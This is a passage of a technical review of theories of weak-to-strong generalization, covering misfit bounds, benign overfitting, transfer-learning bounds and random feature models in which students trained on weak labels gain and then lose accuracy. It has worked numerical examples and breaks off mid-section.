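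A full experiment would start three copies of the strong model from the same weights and train them on the same examples in the same order. The first copy would get the weak labels, the second the correct labels, and the third the correct labels with random flips at the supervisor's error rate. If only the copy with weak labels lost accuracy, and it repeated more of the supervisor's errors as it did, imitation would be the best explanation. If the copy with correct labels also declined, that would suggest finetuning was reducing accuracy regardless of label errors. If accuracy fell with random flips but not with correct labels, memorization would be the more likely cause. Repeating the correct-label run with the examples in a different order would show how much two copies of the same model differ by chance.

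## What theories of fully trained students predict

Several theories of weak-to-strong generalization predict only how accurate a student will be once it has fitted the weak labels as well as it can. Some predict a lasting gain over the weak supervisor and others predict imitation of it. Neither prediction closely resembles accuracy that rises and then falls during training. Most of the apparent conflict between the theories comes from their different assumptions about what the student can represent and how much data it has.

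### The misfit theorem

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) studied regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. They treated each model as a representation, which turns an input into a list of features, followed by a simple function of those features. In their setup, finetuning changes only that function.

Let g be the correct answers, w the supervisor's answers and s the student's. For any two functions a and b, let D(a, b) be the average squared difference between them over the input distribution. The supervisor's error is D(w, g), the student's error is D(s, g) and the misfit is D(s, w). The theorem has three conditions.

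1. The set of functions available to the student is convex, which means that any weighted average of two available functions is also available.
2. The set contains the correct function g.
3. The student is the function in the set that fits the weak labels best, so no other available function has a smaller D(s, w).

Under these conditions,

D(s, g) ≤ D(w, g) − D(s, w)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which measures how much the finished student still disagrees with the supervisor's labels. A larger misfit therefore means a larger guaranteed gain over the supervisor. The theorem holds whatever errors the supervisor makes.

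The proof compares the student with a slightly altered copy of itself.

1. The supervisor's deviation from the truth is w − g = (w − s) + (s − g). Squaring both sides and averaging over inputs gives D(w, g) = D(s, w) + D(s, g) + 2C, where C is the average of (w − s)(s − g). The theorem follows if C is not negative.
2. Move the student a fraction t of the way towards the correct function. The result, s + t(g − s), is still available because the set is convex and contains both s and g.
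3. The squared distance of this new function from the weak labels is D(s, w) + 2tC + t²D(s, g).
4. Since s already fits the labels best, this distance cannot be smaller than D(s, w). Therefore 2C + tD(s, g) ≥ 0 for every t between 0 and 1. As t shrinks to zero the second term vanishes, so C ≥ 0.

Geometrically, the student is the projection of the supervisor onto the set, meaning the nearest point in it. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. When the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the theorem reduces to the Pythagorean theorem and the gain equals the misfit.

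In an invented example, two inputs are equally likely and the correct answer to both is 4. The supervisor answers 7 and 3, so its error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5. The student has to give the same answer to both inputs. The answer that best fits the supervisor's labels is 5, which gives the student a misfit of (2² + 2²)/2 = 4 and an error of 1. The student's error equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit, 5 − 4 = 1.

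A more flexible student could answer the two inputs separately. Its best fit would be 7 and 3, the same answers as the supervisor's, so its misfit would be zero and its error would also be 5. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) point out this limit of the theory in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. If the student can reproduce the supervisor exactly, the best fit is the supervisor itself and the guaranteed gain is zero.

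### Where training time drops out

The proof uses only one fact about training, that the student ends at the best fit. It doesn't depend on how the student reached that point or how accurate it was on the way.

Suppose both students in the example start by answering 0 to everything, and each training step takes them halfway to their converged solutions.

| Step | Restricted student: error | Restricted student: misfit | Flexible student: error | Flexible student: misfit |
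|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 29.00 | 16.00 | 29.00 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 10.25 | 3.25 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 5.56 | 2.31 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 4.39 | 3.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 4.10 | 3.99 | 0.11 |
| Converged | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Both students improve and then get worse, although their misfit falls at every step. The flexible student loses its whole gain. The restricted student satisfies all the conditions of the theorem, but it still comes close to the correct answer and then moves to a worse one. The theorem guarantees only that its final squared error will be at least 4 points lower than the supervisor's.

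The decline also depends on the starting point. If the restricted student had started at 10, it would have approached 5 from above, and its error would have fallen steadily from 36 to 1. The theorem gives the same guarantee in both cases.

An experimenter can't use the theorem to read the gain off the misfit partway through training. After one step, the restricted student's misfit is 10.25, so the formula would put its error below 5 − 10.25, which is impossible. The equation in the first step of the proof does hold at every checkpoint, and it can be rearranged as

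gain = misfit + 2C

where 2C is the rate at which the loss on the weak labels would initially change if the student moved straight towards the correct answers. Early in training, such a move would usually lower the loss, so 2C is negative and the gain is smaller than the misfit. Calculating C requires the correct answers.

The experiments by Charikar and colleagues compare gain and misfit at the end of training. In tests on artificial data, they trained the students for 1,000 epochs and found that the gain was almost equal to the misfit across 100 tasks. This supports the theorem, but the students may have been more accurate earlier in training.

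### Frozen features and full finetuning

In those tests, the student's pretrained network had eight layers and the supervisor's had two. Each network turned an input into 16 features. The researchers then froze the networks and trained only a final linear layer, so the student could only compute weighted sums of its 16 features. The set of these weighted sums is convex, because a weighted average of two linear functions is also linear.

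Freezing the representation limits what the student can fit, because only its last layer can change. The supervisor built its answers from different features, so the student generally cannot reproduce them exactly. More training brings the last layer closer to the projection, which is the closest fit the student's features allow, so some misfit remains however long the run lasts.

Full finetuning also changes the features, so a large network may be able to match the supervisor's answers almost exactly, including the errors. Longer training can then reduce the misfit between student and supervisor towards zero, and the guaranteed gain shrinks with it. OpenAI's runs were too short to show how far the misfit would fall.

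Full finetuning also breaks the convexity condition, since averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of the same size can compute. Without convexity, the best fit can be worse than the supervisor. Suppose the student in the two-input example can output only the correct answers (4 and 4) or the answers 9 and 1. The second pair fits the supervisor's 7 and 3 better, with a misfit of 4 instead of 5, but its error is 17, compared with the supervisor's 5.

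Charikar and colleagues tested students whose possible functions form a non-convex set by adding a nonlinearity after the last layer. The gain still tracked the misfit for all three nonlinearities they tried. This is encouraging, but the representation stayed frozen, so the students could change much less than under full finetuning.

Freezing the features does not help if they already contain the supervisor's mistakes, as they did in OpenAI's linear-probe experiment. A useful restriction rules out those mistakes but still allows the correct answers. Without correct labels, an experimenter has no simple way to check that a representation does both.

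### Finite data and classification

Real students train on a limited sample, and the functions they can learn rarely include the true one. Charikar and colleagues therefore proved a second version of the theorem, which adds three error terms to the bound. One is proportional to √ε, where ε is the error of the best function the student can learn. The other two shrink with the fourth root of the number of weakly labelled examples, so halving them takes sixteen times as many examples.

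These terms can be large. The researchers trained a last layer on top of a pretrained chemistry model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using eight supervisors. The simple formula, supervisor's error minus misfit, predicted student errors from 0.90 to 1.20. The actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher in all eight cases. On a dataset about solubility in water, four of the eight predicted errors were negative. The formula was still useful for ranking students, since on both datasets the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

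Classification needs a different argument, because squared error is not the usual loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to cross-entropy, with an important change to training. Ordinary cross-entropy averages the log of the student's probabilities, weighted by the supervisor's. Their method minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, weighted by the student's probabilities:

reverse KL divergence = average of Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]

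where p and q are again the student's and the supervisor's probabilities, and the sum runs over the possible answers. If the student's options are convex and include the truth, its cross-entropy against the correct answers is at most the supervisor's minus this divergence.

A standard logistic classifier doesn't meet the convexity condition because the average of two logistic curves is usually not logistic. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by averaging k classifiers on top of a frozen representation, which leaves an extra error that shrinks as 1/√k. They used 100 classifiers in their main experiments. The students, three larger GPT-2 models, had a lower test loss than their supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, on all four text datasets.

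However, the gain was smaller than the misfit. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the difference to the failure of this assumption, which did not hold even when they trained on correct labels. OpenAI's runs are further from the theorem's assumptions because they used ordinary cross-entropy and full finetuning.

A theorem's guarantee about loss does not extend to accuracy, which can fall during training while the loss is still improving. Suppose a student gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 on each of two yes/no questions, and later gives it 0.95 on one and 0.49 on the other. Its average squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.13, but its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

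Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, object that earlier theories do not explain why finetuning should reach the projection. Their alternative averages over many repetitions of the experiment with differently trained supervisors. If a student's predictions match the average prediction of the supervisors that could have produced it, then its error under squared loss is, on average, the supervisor's error minus the misfit. This result does not require the set of available functions to be convex or to contain the true function.

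The general inequality in this theory also holds without a best fit, so it would apply at any checkpoint, with an additional term for how far the student is from that average supervisor. Researchers could in principle track this term through a training run, but it is hard to calculate because it requires knowing which supervisors could have produced the student.

With unlimited data, a student that copies its supervisor exactly could have come from only that supervisor, so it has no misfit and no gain. Xu and colleagues show how limited data can prevent this. In a linear example with a small ridge penalty on the weights, the supervisor has random weights with variance B, and the student sees γ weakly labelled examples per supervisor weight, where γ is below 1. As the student becomes very large, the misfit approaches

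B(1 − γ)

and the student keeps a gain of at least that size. With γ = 0.25 the gain is at least 0.75B, but the guarantee disappears as γ approaches 1. Random variation makes up almost all of the supervisor's predictions in this example, so the student gains simply by failing to learn some of it.

### Fitting every weak label without copying the supervisor

Limited data can also protect a student that fits all its training labels. When a linear model has more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly but give different answers on new inputs. Gradient descent started from zero weights tends towards the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights.

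Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyse a student of this kind. Their assumptions are

- The features follow a Gaussian distribution, and there are many more of them than training examples.
- A small group of favoured features varies much more than the rest, and the correct label is the sign of one favoured feature.
- The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, but its favoured features stand out less. The student could therefore copy the supervisor exactly.
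- The supervisor is the minimum-norm fit to n correct labels. The student is the minimum-norm fit to a larger number of the supervisor's labels, n^u with u > 1.

The main result covers cases in which the supervisor's accuracy approaches random guessing as n grows. With too few weak labels, the student's accuracy also approaches random guessing. Once the number of weak labels passes a threshold, the student's error on new inputs goes to zero, even though it has fitted every wrong label in its training set.

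A student that fits all the weak labels, including the errors, can still generalize well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. The minimum-norm fit uses a favoured feature heavily because that feature can change the output with only a small weight. The weak labels contain a faint trace of the correct feature, which adds up over many examples. The student fits the errors by putting tiny weights on a huge number of other features, and these have little combined effect on a new input.

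Wu and Sahai express the student's output on a new input as R times the correct feature plus random noise, with both scaled to the same variance. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(R)/π

Accuracy is 53% when R is 0.1, 75% when R is 1 and 97% when R is 10. R shrinks to zero in one phase and grows without limit in the other.

The threshold depends on how strongly each model's features favour the right direction. Suppose both models have n^p features, of which n^r are favoured, and the favoured ones account for a share n^−q of the student's total variance and n^−q′ of the supervisor's. The student succeeds when

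u > q′ + r − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

For example, p = 2, r = 0.5, q = 0.75 and q′ = 1.1 put the threshold at u = 1.1. The student performs at chance with fewer than about n^1.1 weak labels and becomes nearly perfect with more. The theorem covers this case up to n^1.25 labels. For n = 10,000, which gives the model 100 million features, the theorem therefore predicts a nearly perfect student between very roughly 25,000 and 100,000 weak labels. These counts are only illustrative because the theory gives growth rates.

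These phases depend on the amount of data, not on training time, because every student in the theorem has finished training. Wu and Sahai expect a third phase, in which the student imitates its supervisor, once the weak labels far outnumber the features. They have not proved this, but it fits the argument that unlimited data leads to perfect imitation.

The result may apply to finetuning when a network's weights barely move from their pretrained values. The network then behaves approximately like a linear model with very many fixed features, and the minimum-norm fit is the smallest change to the weights that reproduces the labels. It's unclear how well this describes OpenAI's students.

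There is some evidence that larger networks can overfit harmlessly in practice. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise* (2026) describes image classifiers trained on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Larger convolutional and residual networks had their best observed test performance after memorizing all the training labels, and stopping early brought no visible benefit. However, because the wrong labels were random, they did not follow a supervisor's rule that the networks could learn. The same paper notes that in theories of shallow networks, by contrast, accuracy eventually falls as the network fits noisy labels.

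In Oh and colleagues' theory, a student trained on a finite sample does not strictly need early stopping to beat its supervisor. They contrast this with a theory that assumes unlimited data, where training minimizes the loss over the whole distribution and early stopping becomes essential.

### The case that finetuning leads to imitation

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about training directly on weak labels. They treat a pretrained language model as a mixture of "concepts", such as personas, each represented by a linear function. The task is to bring out one concept. The supervisor has the right concept but gets some of its content wrong.

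In their model, ordinary finetuning fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength η pulls the student towards its pretrained starting point. When the supervisor is systematically biased, they prove that the student's expected error is at least

(B_w + η²B_s + ηK)/(1 + η)²

Here B_w is the supervisor's squared bias, B_s is the original strong model's squared bias, and K is a non-negative number that depends on how well each model matches the desired concept. With no penalty, the bound equals B_w, so the student can't beat its supervisor. With a very strong penalty, the bound approaches B_s, the error of a student that has hardly changed.

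Between those extremes, the bound allows the student to be better than both the supervisor and the original model, though the proof rules out a perfect student. For example, with invented values of B_w = 0.4, B_s = 0.5 and K = 0.1, the bound is 0.40 at η = 0 and 0.25 at η = 1, and it tends to 0.50 as η grows. With plenty of data, the student is a weighted average of the supervisor and the original model, and the average of two wrong answers can be closer to the truth than either one.

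Somerstep and colleagues describe the penalty partly as a stand-in for a limited number of epochs, so longer training would correspond to a smaller η. As η falls, the student moves from the original model towards the supervisor, and its error can fall and then rise again. Their argument for imitation is therefore compatible with a temporary gain, although the penalty only approximates early stopping.

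*What Makes a Strong Model* (2026) connects training duration to weak-to-strong generalization more directly, in linear regression. It derives conditions under which a student trained for fewer steps than its supervisor filters out some of the supervisor's noise and has lower error. In that theory, the student gains from its limited training rather than from a richer representation.

Somerstep and colleagues also finetuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on answers from much smaller models. In one test, the students had to learn to talk like a pirate from supervisors that had the style but often got facts wrong. The students learned the style, but their answers became substantially less accurate than before finetuning. The decline was larger with worse supervisors. On mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo often lost accuracy too.

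In these experiments, Somerstep and colleagues use a stricter baseline than PGR does, counting a success only if the student beats the original strong model, not just its supervisor. As with OpenAI's chess students, measuring performance only before and after finetuning cannot show whether it peaked in between.

Having the strong model rewrite the labels gave better results. It was given some weakly labelled examples in its prompt, answered the remaining questions and was then finetuned on those answers. On a test of truthfulness, GPT-4o-mini then received content scores between 7.1 and 7.6 out of 10, depending on the supervisor. When the supervisors instead trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which in turn trained GPT-4o-mini, the scores were between 2.9 and 5.3. Better labels thus avoided much of the damage without relying on stopping training at the right time.

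### Which declines conflict with the theories

These results constrain only the student's final performance, so a rise and fall in accuracy during training does not by itself contradict them. For a student fully trained with squared error, the misfit theorem rules out some final outcomes.

| Position of the converged student | Compatible with the theorem's conditions? |
|---|---|
| Worse than at its peak, but ahead of the supervisor by at least the misfit | Yes |
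| Level with the supervisor and giving the same answers on new inputs | Yes |
| Level with the supervisor but giving different answers on new inputs | No |
| Worse than the supervisor | No |

Most of OpenAI's students were still ahead of their supervisors when training stopped, so their decline does not conflict with the theorem. The GPT-2-XL student of Yao and colleagues fell below its supervisor, which is harder to reconcile with the theorem. This does not refute the theorem, which bounds squared error rather than accuracy and, in its simplest form, assumes unlimited data. But it shows that we cannot assume the guarantee holds in practical finetuning without checking its conditions.

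The observed declines conflict with a broader reading of the theory, in which disagreement with the supervisor always measures improvement. Charikar and colleagues note that in their setting, misfit with the supervisor only moves the student in the right direction. That holds for the projection, but a student that is still training or has memorized its examples can also disagree with the supervisor by making new errors.

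Wu and Sahai show that a student can keep its gain even after fitting every weak label. It still answers new questions correctly because the sample is too small to force it to adopt the supervisor's rule. Somerstep and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for a student with far fewer parameters than examples, which learns the supervisor's bias when it fits the labels closely. A long finetuning run could preserve or erase the student's gain, depending on how many weak labels there are and how easily the student can represent their errors.

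## Random feature models, where the rise and fall can be calculated

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model simple enough that the student's error can be calculated at every moment of training. This includes the period when the student's gain over its supervisor appears and then shrinks, which theories of the fully trained student leave out. The student has no pretraining and differs from its supervisor only in size, yet it can become much more accurate than the supervisor before falling back to the supervisor's level.

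### A narrow supervisor and a wide student

Both models are networks with two layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by its own random weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the main case this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The second layer adds up the results:

f(x) = (1/√M) Σ wᵢ σ(uᵢ · x)

Here M is the number of units (the width), uᵢ holds the random weights of unit i, and σ is the nonlinear function. Training changes only the second-layer weights wᵢ, so the units act as fixed random features.

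The task is regression. The supervisor has few units and trains on correct answers over the whole population of inputs until its average squared error is as low as its units allow. It has unlimited data, so all its remaining errors come from having too few units. The student has many more units, and infinitely many in the theory. It starts with an output of zero and trains on the supervisor's outputs, also over the whole population.

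A student this wide can match the supervisor exactly, so it converges to the supervisor, and the misfit theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. Training also puts no penalty on the weights, so any gain has to come from stopping early.

### Why some components come before others

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, each in the direction that reduces it fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, so training time t is continuous instead of a count of steps. With fixed features, a short calculation gives the student's path.

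1. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the unit's output multiplied by the remaining difference between the label and the student's answer, averaged over all inputs.
2. The student's answer on an input x therefore changes at a rate equal to the average, over all inputs x′, of K(x, x′) × [label(x′) − student(x′)]. The kernel K(x, x′) is the average over units of the unit's output on x times its output on x′. It is large when the two inputs activate the same units.
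3. Averaging a function against the kernel usually changes its shape. For certain functions, called eigenfunctions, it changes only the size, and the factor by which the size changes is the eigenvalue λ. Every function the student can learn is a sum of eigenfunctions, each with its own coefficient.
4. Suppose an eigenfunction has coefficient a in the weak labels and c in the student's current output. The rule in step 2 then reduces to dc/dt = λ(a − c). Since c starts at zero, the solution is

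c(t) = a(1 − e^(−λt))

This assumes a loss of half the average squared error. Without the half, everything happens twice as fast.

The student learns each component of the labels at a different speed. It covers 63% of the distance to a component by t = 1/λ and 95% by t = 3/λ, so a component with eigenvalue 0.05 takes twenty times as long as one with eigenvalue 1. The speed does not depend on whether the component is correct. Early stopping helps if the target lies in components with large eigenvalues and the supervisor's errors lie in components with small ones.

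### An example with two components

Suppose the target has a coefficient of 1 on an eigenfunction with λ = 1 and nothing else. The supervisor gets this part right but adds an error with coefficient 0.5 on an eigenfunction with λ = 0.05. Its squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. The student's error is

e^(−2t) + 0.25(1 − e^(−0.05t))²

The first term is the part of the target that the student has not yet learned, and the second is the part of the supervisor's error it has already copied.

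| Time | Student's error against the truth | Student's error against the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.362 |
| 3.3 | 0.007 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.092 |
| 30 | 0.151 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.247 | 0.000 |

The student does best near t = 3.3, where its error is less than a thirtieth of the supervisor's. By t = 100 it has lost almost all of that gain. If we define PGR with errors instead of accuracies and take zero error as the ceiling, it peaks at 0.97 and ends at 0.01. As in the earlier examples, the training loss falls throughout.

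The stopping time does not have to be exact. The student's error is below a tenth of the supervisor's from about t = 1.9 to t = 7.6, so an experimenter could train for twice the ideal time and still keep most of the gain. This tolerance comes from the large difference between the eigenvalues. If both eigenvalues were 1, the student's lowest error would be 0.20, only slightly better than the supervisor's 0.25. If the original eigenvalues were swapped, so that the supervisor's error had λ = 1 and the target had λ = 0.05, the student's error would approach 0.25 from above and the student would never beat the supervisor.

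### Why the supervisor's errors come late

We assumed in the example that the supervisor's error lies on a small eigenvalue. In the networks that Medvedev and colleagues study, the error tends to lie there because of the way narrow networks fail.

When the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, a family of polynomials grouped by degree. There are about d^k independent harmonics of degree k, and each has an eigenvalue of order 1/d^(k+1). Each additional degree therefore slows learning by a factor of about d. (ReLU networks of this kind cannot represent odd degrees from three upwards, so those drop out.)

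A target that is a low-degree polynomial lies along the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. A narrow supervisor cannot produce such a polynomial exactly, because each ReLU unit has a kink and therefore contains harmonics of many degrees. With enough units, the unwanted harmonics would cancel. With only a few, a random remainder is left over. Most of it has a high degree, because most harmonics do, so the student learns it last.

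Medvedev and colleagues turn this into two theorems. One covers ReLU networks with inputs on the sphere. The target is a polynomial of degree at most k that the features can represent, such as an even polynomial, scaled so that its average square is 1. The supervisor's width m has to be at least of order d^(2k). If the student stops at a time of order log m, then with high probability

student error ≤ constant × (supervisor error)^1.49

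The dimension d stays fixed while m grows, and the constant may depend on d. Ignoring the constant, a supervisor error of 0.01 would give a student error of about 0.001.

The logarithm in the stopping time comes from two competing terms in the proof. The unlearned part of the target shrinks exponentially with time, while the error copied from slow components grows at most quadratically. Training for a time of order log m makes the first term negligible but multiplies the second by only about (log m)².

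The other theorem covers linear networks, whose units apply no nonlinear function. The random weights vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, and the target depends only on those few. With a stopping time that again grows logarithmically, the student's error is at most about the square of the supervisor's, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, a supervisor error of 0.01 would give a student error of at most roughly 0.0001.

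Medvedev and colleagues also simulated ReLU networks with 32 input dimensions, a student of width 16,384 and supervisors of widths from 16 to 256. When training stopped at a suitable time, the students had clearly lower errors than their supervisors, and the gain faded with further training. These supervisors are narrower than the ReLU theorem requires, since d^(2k) is 1,024 even for a target of degree one. The theorem leaves out the constant in front of d^(2k), so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the width requirement is stricter than necessary.

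### Why the gain is at most quadratic

Early stopping can remove only part of the supervisor's error. Let L be that error, for a target whose average square is 1. A supervisor trained as well as possible has errors that are uncorrelated with its own output, since otherwise rescaling the output would improve it. It follows that

supervisor's output = (1 − L) × target + r

where r is uncorrelated with the target and has an average square of L(1 − L). The supervisor's error therefore has two sources:

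L = L² + L(1 − L)

The L² term arises because the supervisor reproduces only a fraction 1 − L of the target, and the L(1 − L) term comes from the unwanted remainder r. A student that stops early can avoid most of r, but the labels contain no information that would let it scale the target back up. If the target is a single eigenfunction, the student's coefficient on it rises from zero towards 1 − L and never exceeds it, so the student's error is at least L².

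The two-component example seems to break this limit, since 0.007 is well below 0.25² = 0.0625. Its supervisor was not trained as well as possible, though. Multiplying that supervisor's output by 0.8 lowers its error from 0.25 to 0.20, of which 0.04 is shortfall on the target and 0.16 is unwanted output. A student of this better supervisor has an error of

(0.2 + 0.8e^(−t))² + 0.16(1 − e^(−0.05t))²

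Its lowest value, reached near t = 4.75, is about 0.050, which is above the limit of 0.2² = 0.04. The better supervisor produces a worse student here because its labels understate the part of the answer that matters.

A slightly weaker limit holds for targets with several components. If a student starts at zero and moves each component towards its value in the labels, its average square never exceeds that of the labels, which is 1 − L. Since the target's average square is 1, the student's root-mean-square distance from the target is at least 1 − √(1 − L). This is at least L/2, so the student's error is at least L²/4. Medvedev and colleagues prove that limits of this kind apply to arbitrary features and a broad class of learning rules, even if pretraining has given the student more informative features.

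They conclude that a student can approach zero error only if its supervisor does. If always answering zero gives a squared error of 1, a supervisor with an error of 0.9 cannot produce a student with an error below about 0.47. Wu and Sahai find that a supervisor barely better than chance can produce a nearly perfect student, largely because they measure classification accuracy instead of squared error. In two-way classification only the sign of the output counts, so a student that outputs a tenth of the correct function has a squared error of 0.81 but makes no mistakes. The quadratic limit applies to squared error and does not determine how far accuracy can rise.

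### A sharper calculation from October 2026

For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues could prove an exponent of 1.49, short of the limit of 2. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, argue that the student can reach that limit. They keep the same setup, in which the student starts at zero and trains without a penalty, so the gain again comes from early stopping.

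Their method replaces the errors of randomly drawn networks with fixed formulas that the random errors should approach as the dimension grows. The supervisor's capacity enters through a single number ν, which solves

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + ν) = m

Each term is close to 1 when λᵢ is much larger than ν and close to 0 when it is much smaller. The sum therefore roughly counts the eigenvalues above ν, and ν marks the edge of what m units can represent. For a target on a single eigenvalue λ, the supervisor's error is L = ν/(λ + ν) and the student's is

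[L + (1 − L)e^(−λt)]² + L(1 − L)R(t)

where R(t) is the share of the supervisor's unwanted output that the student has copied by time t. It rises from 0 to 1. The first term falls to L² and the second rises to L(1 − L), so the student ends with the supervisor's error, as it must.

Suppose one direction has eigenvalue 1 and carries the target, a million others have eigenvalue 0.0001, and the supervisor has 10,000 units. The formulas give ν ≈ 0.0099 and a supervisor error of about 0.0098. By t = 14, the student's error is about 0.0001, a hundredth of the supervisor's. The error then rises because of the slow directions, but it doesn't reach 0.004 until t = 10,000.

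For ReLU networks, Oliveira and Paquette take a target made of harmonics of one degree k and a supervisor of width d^α. They find a quadratic gain whenever α is greater than k, if training stops at

T = [log m + log(1/L)]/λ

where λ is the eigenvalue of the target. The earlier bound needed α to exceed 2k before it showed any improvement in this setting. For a target of degree two in 100 dimensions, that is the difference between a supervisor with more than about ten thousand units and one with more than about a hundred million.

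The formulas also cover stopping too early or too late. The next table is for a degree-two target and a supervisor of width d⁵, whose error shrinks like d^(−3) as the dimension d grows. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Stopping time | Highest degree learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| d² | 1 | Does not shrink |
| d³ | 2 | d^(−6) |
| d⁵ | 4 | d^(−5) |
| d⁷ | 6 | d^(−3) |

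At d³ the student has learned the target and little else, and its error is the square of the supervisor's. At d⁵ it has also learned the unwanted harmonics of degree four, so it has lost some of its improvement but is still much more accurate than the supervisor. At d⁷ it has reached the degrees where most of the supervisor's error lies, and no improvement remains except perhaps a constant factor. Stopping too early is worse than stopping too late in this model, because a student that stops before learning the target can be much less accurate than its supervisor, while one that trains for too long ends up about as accurate.

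A target with several components may have no good stopping time. Oliveira and Paquette combine a large part of degree two with a very small part of degree four, again with a supervisor of width d⁵ and an error of order d^(−3). A target made of either part alone would allow a quadratic gain, to an error of order d^(−6). With the combined target, the best possible error is of order d^(−5), because by the time the student has learned the small degree-four part, it has also copied the supervisor's degree-four errors on the large part.

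A narrower supervisor gives a worse result. If its width is only d³, it hardly learns the degree-four part, so its labels carry almost no information about that part. Early stopping can filter out errors the supervisor adds, but it cannot recover information missing from the labels, so no stopping time improves on the supervisor by more than a constant factor.

These results are less secure than those of Medvedev and colleagues, whose bounds hold for actual random networks. Oliveira and Paquette assume that the true errors follow their formulas, which they derived for Gaussian features. They have not proved this for ReLU features and two-stage training. They also say that language models generated some of the smaller proofs, including those for the mixed targets.

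Their simulations support the assumption for single-degree targets. They fitted eight random supervisors, each with 21,952 units, to a degree-two target in 28 dimensions and computed the student's error exactly for each. At the recommended stopping time, the average student error was 1.067 times the square of the average supervisor error, and the formulas predicted 1.066. In smaller dimensions, the formulas underestimated the student's error, by 15% at d = 8 and 4% at d = 16. The curves for different supervisors were almost identical before the stopping time and spread out afterwards, as we would expect if the student first learns the shared target and then each supervisor's random errors.

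### How well the model fits language models

The random feature model reproduces the shape of OpenAI's accuracy curves without memorization, because the student trains on the whole population. The model makes three assumptions that finetuning may not satisfy.

The first assumption is that the features are fixed. This is reasonable for a linear probe, and perhaps for finetuning that barely changes the weights. But most weak-to-strong experiments update the whole network, and Burns and colleagues got larger gains that way than by training only a final layer. When the features change, the kernel and its eigenvalues change too, so a component that was learned slowly at the start may later be learned quickly. The decline does not seem to depend on fixed features, because Oh and colleagues also find it in students that learn their own features.

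The assumption of unlimited data best fits OpenAI's single-pass reward-modelling runs. It fits less well for runs of many epochs on a few thousand examples, because these also allow memorization, which the random feature model leaves out. The supervisor also has unlimited data, so it makes none of the errors that a real small model makes from seeing too few examples.

The result depends most on the third assumption, that the target lies on quickly learned components. For random features on a sphere, this means that the target is a low-degree polynomial, but the question of which reply people prefer has no obvious degree. Pretraining might make this assumption hold by giving the student strong features for the tasks people care about, which would put the correct answers on components with large eigenvalues. That would connect this mechanism to Burns and colleagues' explanation of the gain,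 although Medvedev and colleagues show that a gain can occur without any pretraining.

OpenAI's experiments with different kinds of error fit this reading. Students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than a real supervisor's errors, as they would if prompt length corresponded to a component with a large eigenvalue. Random errors are spread over all components, so only a small part of them would be easy to learn. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, copying it was probably the fastest component to learn, and the student did not improve on the supervisor. These experiments don't test the reading directly, because the eigenvalues are inferred from how fast the students learned rather than measured separately.

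The model may also explain why OpenAI's students declined during the run only when the compute gap was large. A narrower supervisor has a larger ν, so its errors lie on larger eigenvalues and the student copies them sooner. In Oliveira and Paquette's setting, the time the student takes to copy most of the errors is roughly proportional to the supervisor's width. In a run of fixed length, a student with a very weak supervisor could therefore pass its peak while a student with a better one was still improving. The analogy applies only when the gap is larger because the supervisor is weaker. The theory assumes an infinitely wide student, so it cannot show what happens as the student grows.

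A more direct test would measure the kernel of a pretrained model before finetuning. Researchers could compute its largest eigenvalues and their eigenfunctions on a few thousand questions, then check how much of the correct answers and the supervisor's errors lies along each eigenfunction. If the same mechanism operates in language models, the correct answers should be concentrated on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues and the errors on those with smaller ones. Tasks with a wider separation should also have later and shallower declines. If the correct answers and errors overlap, the rise and fall in language models must have another cause, such as changes in the features during training.

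## Students that learn their own features

A student in the random feature model has fixed features, so it learns each component of the labels at a constant speed. A student that also trains its features can learn faster or slower over time, or lose something it learned earlier, depending on which labels it already fits. Oh and colleagues study such students using small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every part of an input. Their analysis explains the early gain in the run with 20,000 examples and may explain why the gain later disappeared.

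### Easy signals, hard signals and noise

Every input in the model has one of two labels and consists of three patches in random order. Two patches carry signals that reveal the label, and the third contains only noise. Similarly, the face and tail in a photograph of a dog might identify the animal, while the grass behind it does not.

Each label has an easy signal and a hard signal. The easy signal is always the same vector, µ. The hard signal is a vector ν with a random sign, so it appears as ν about half of the time and as −ν otherwise. The signal vectors are at right angles to one another and to the noise. The simulations used this mix of inputs:

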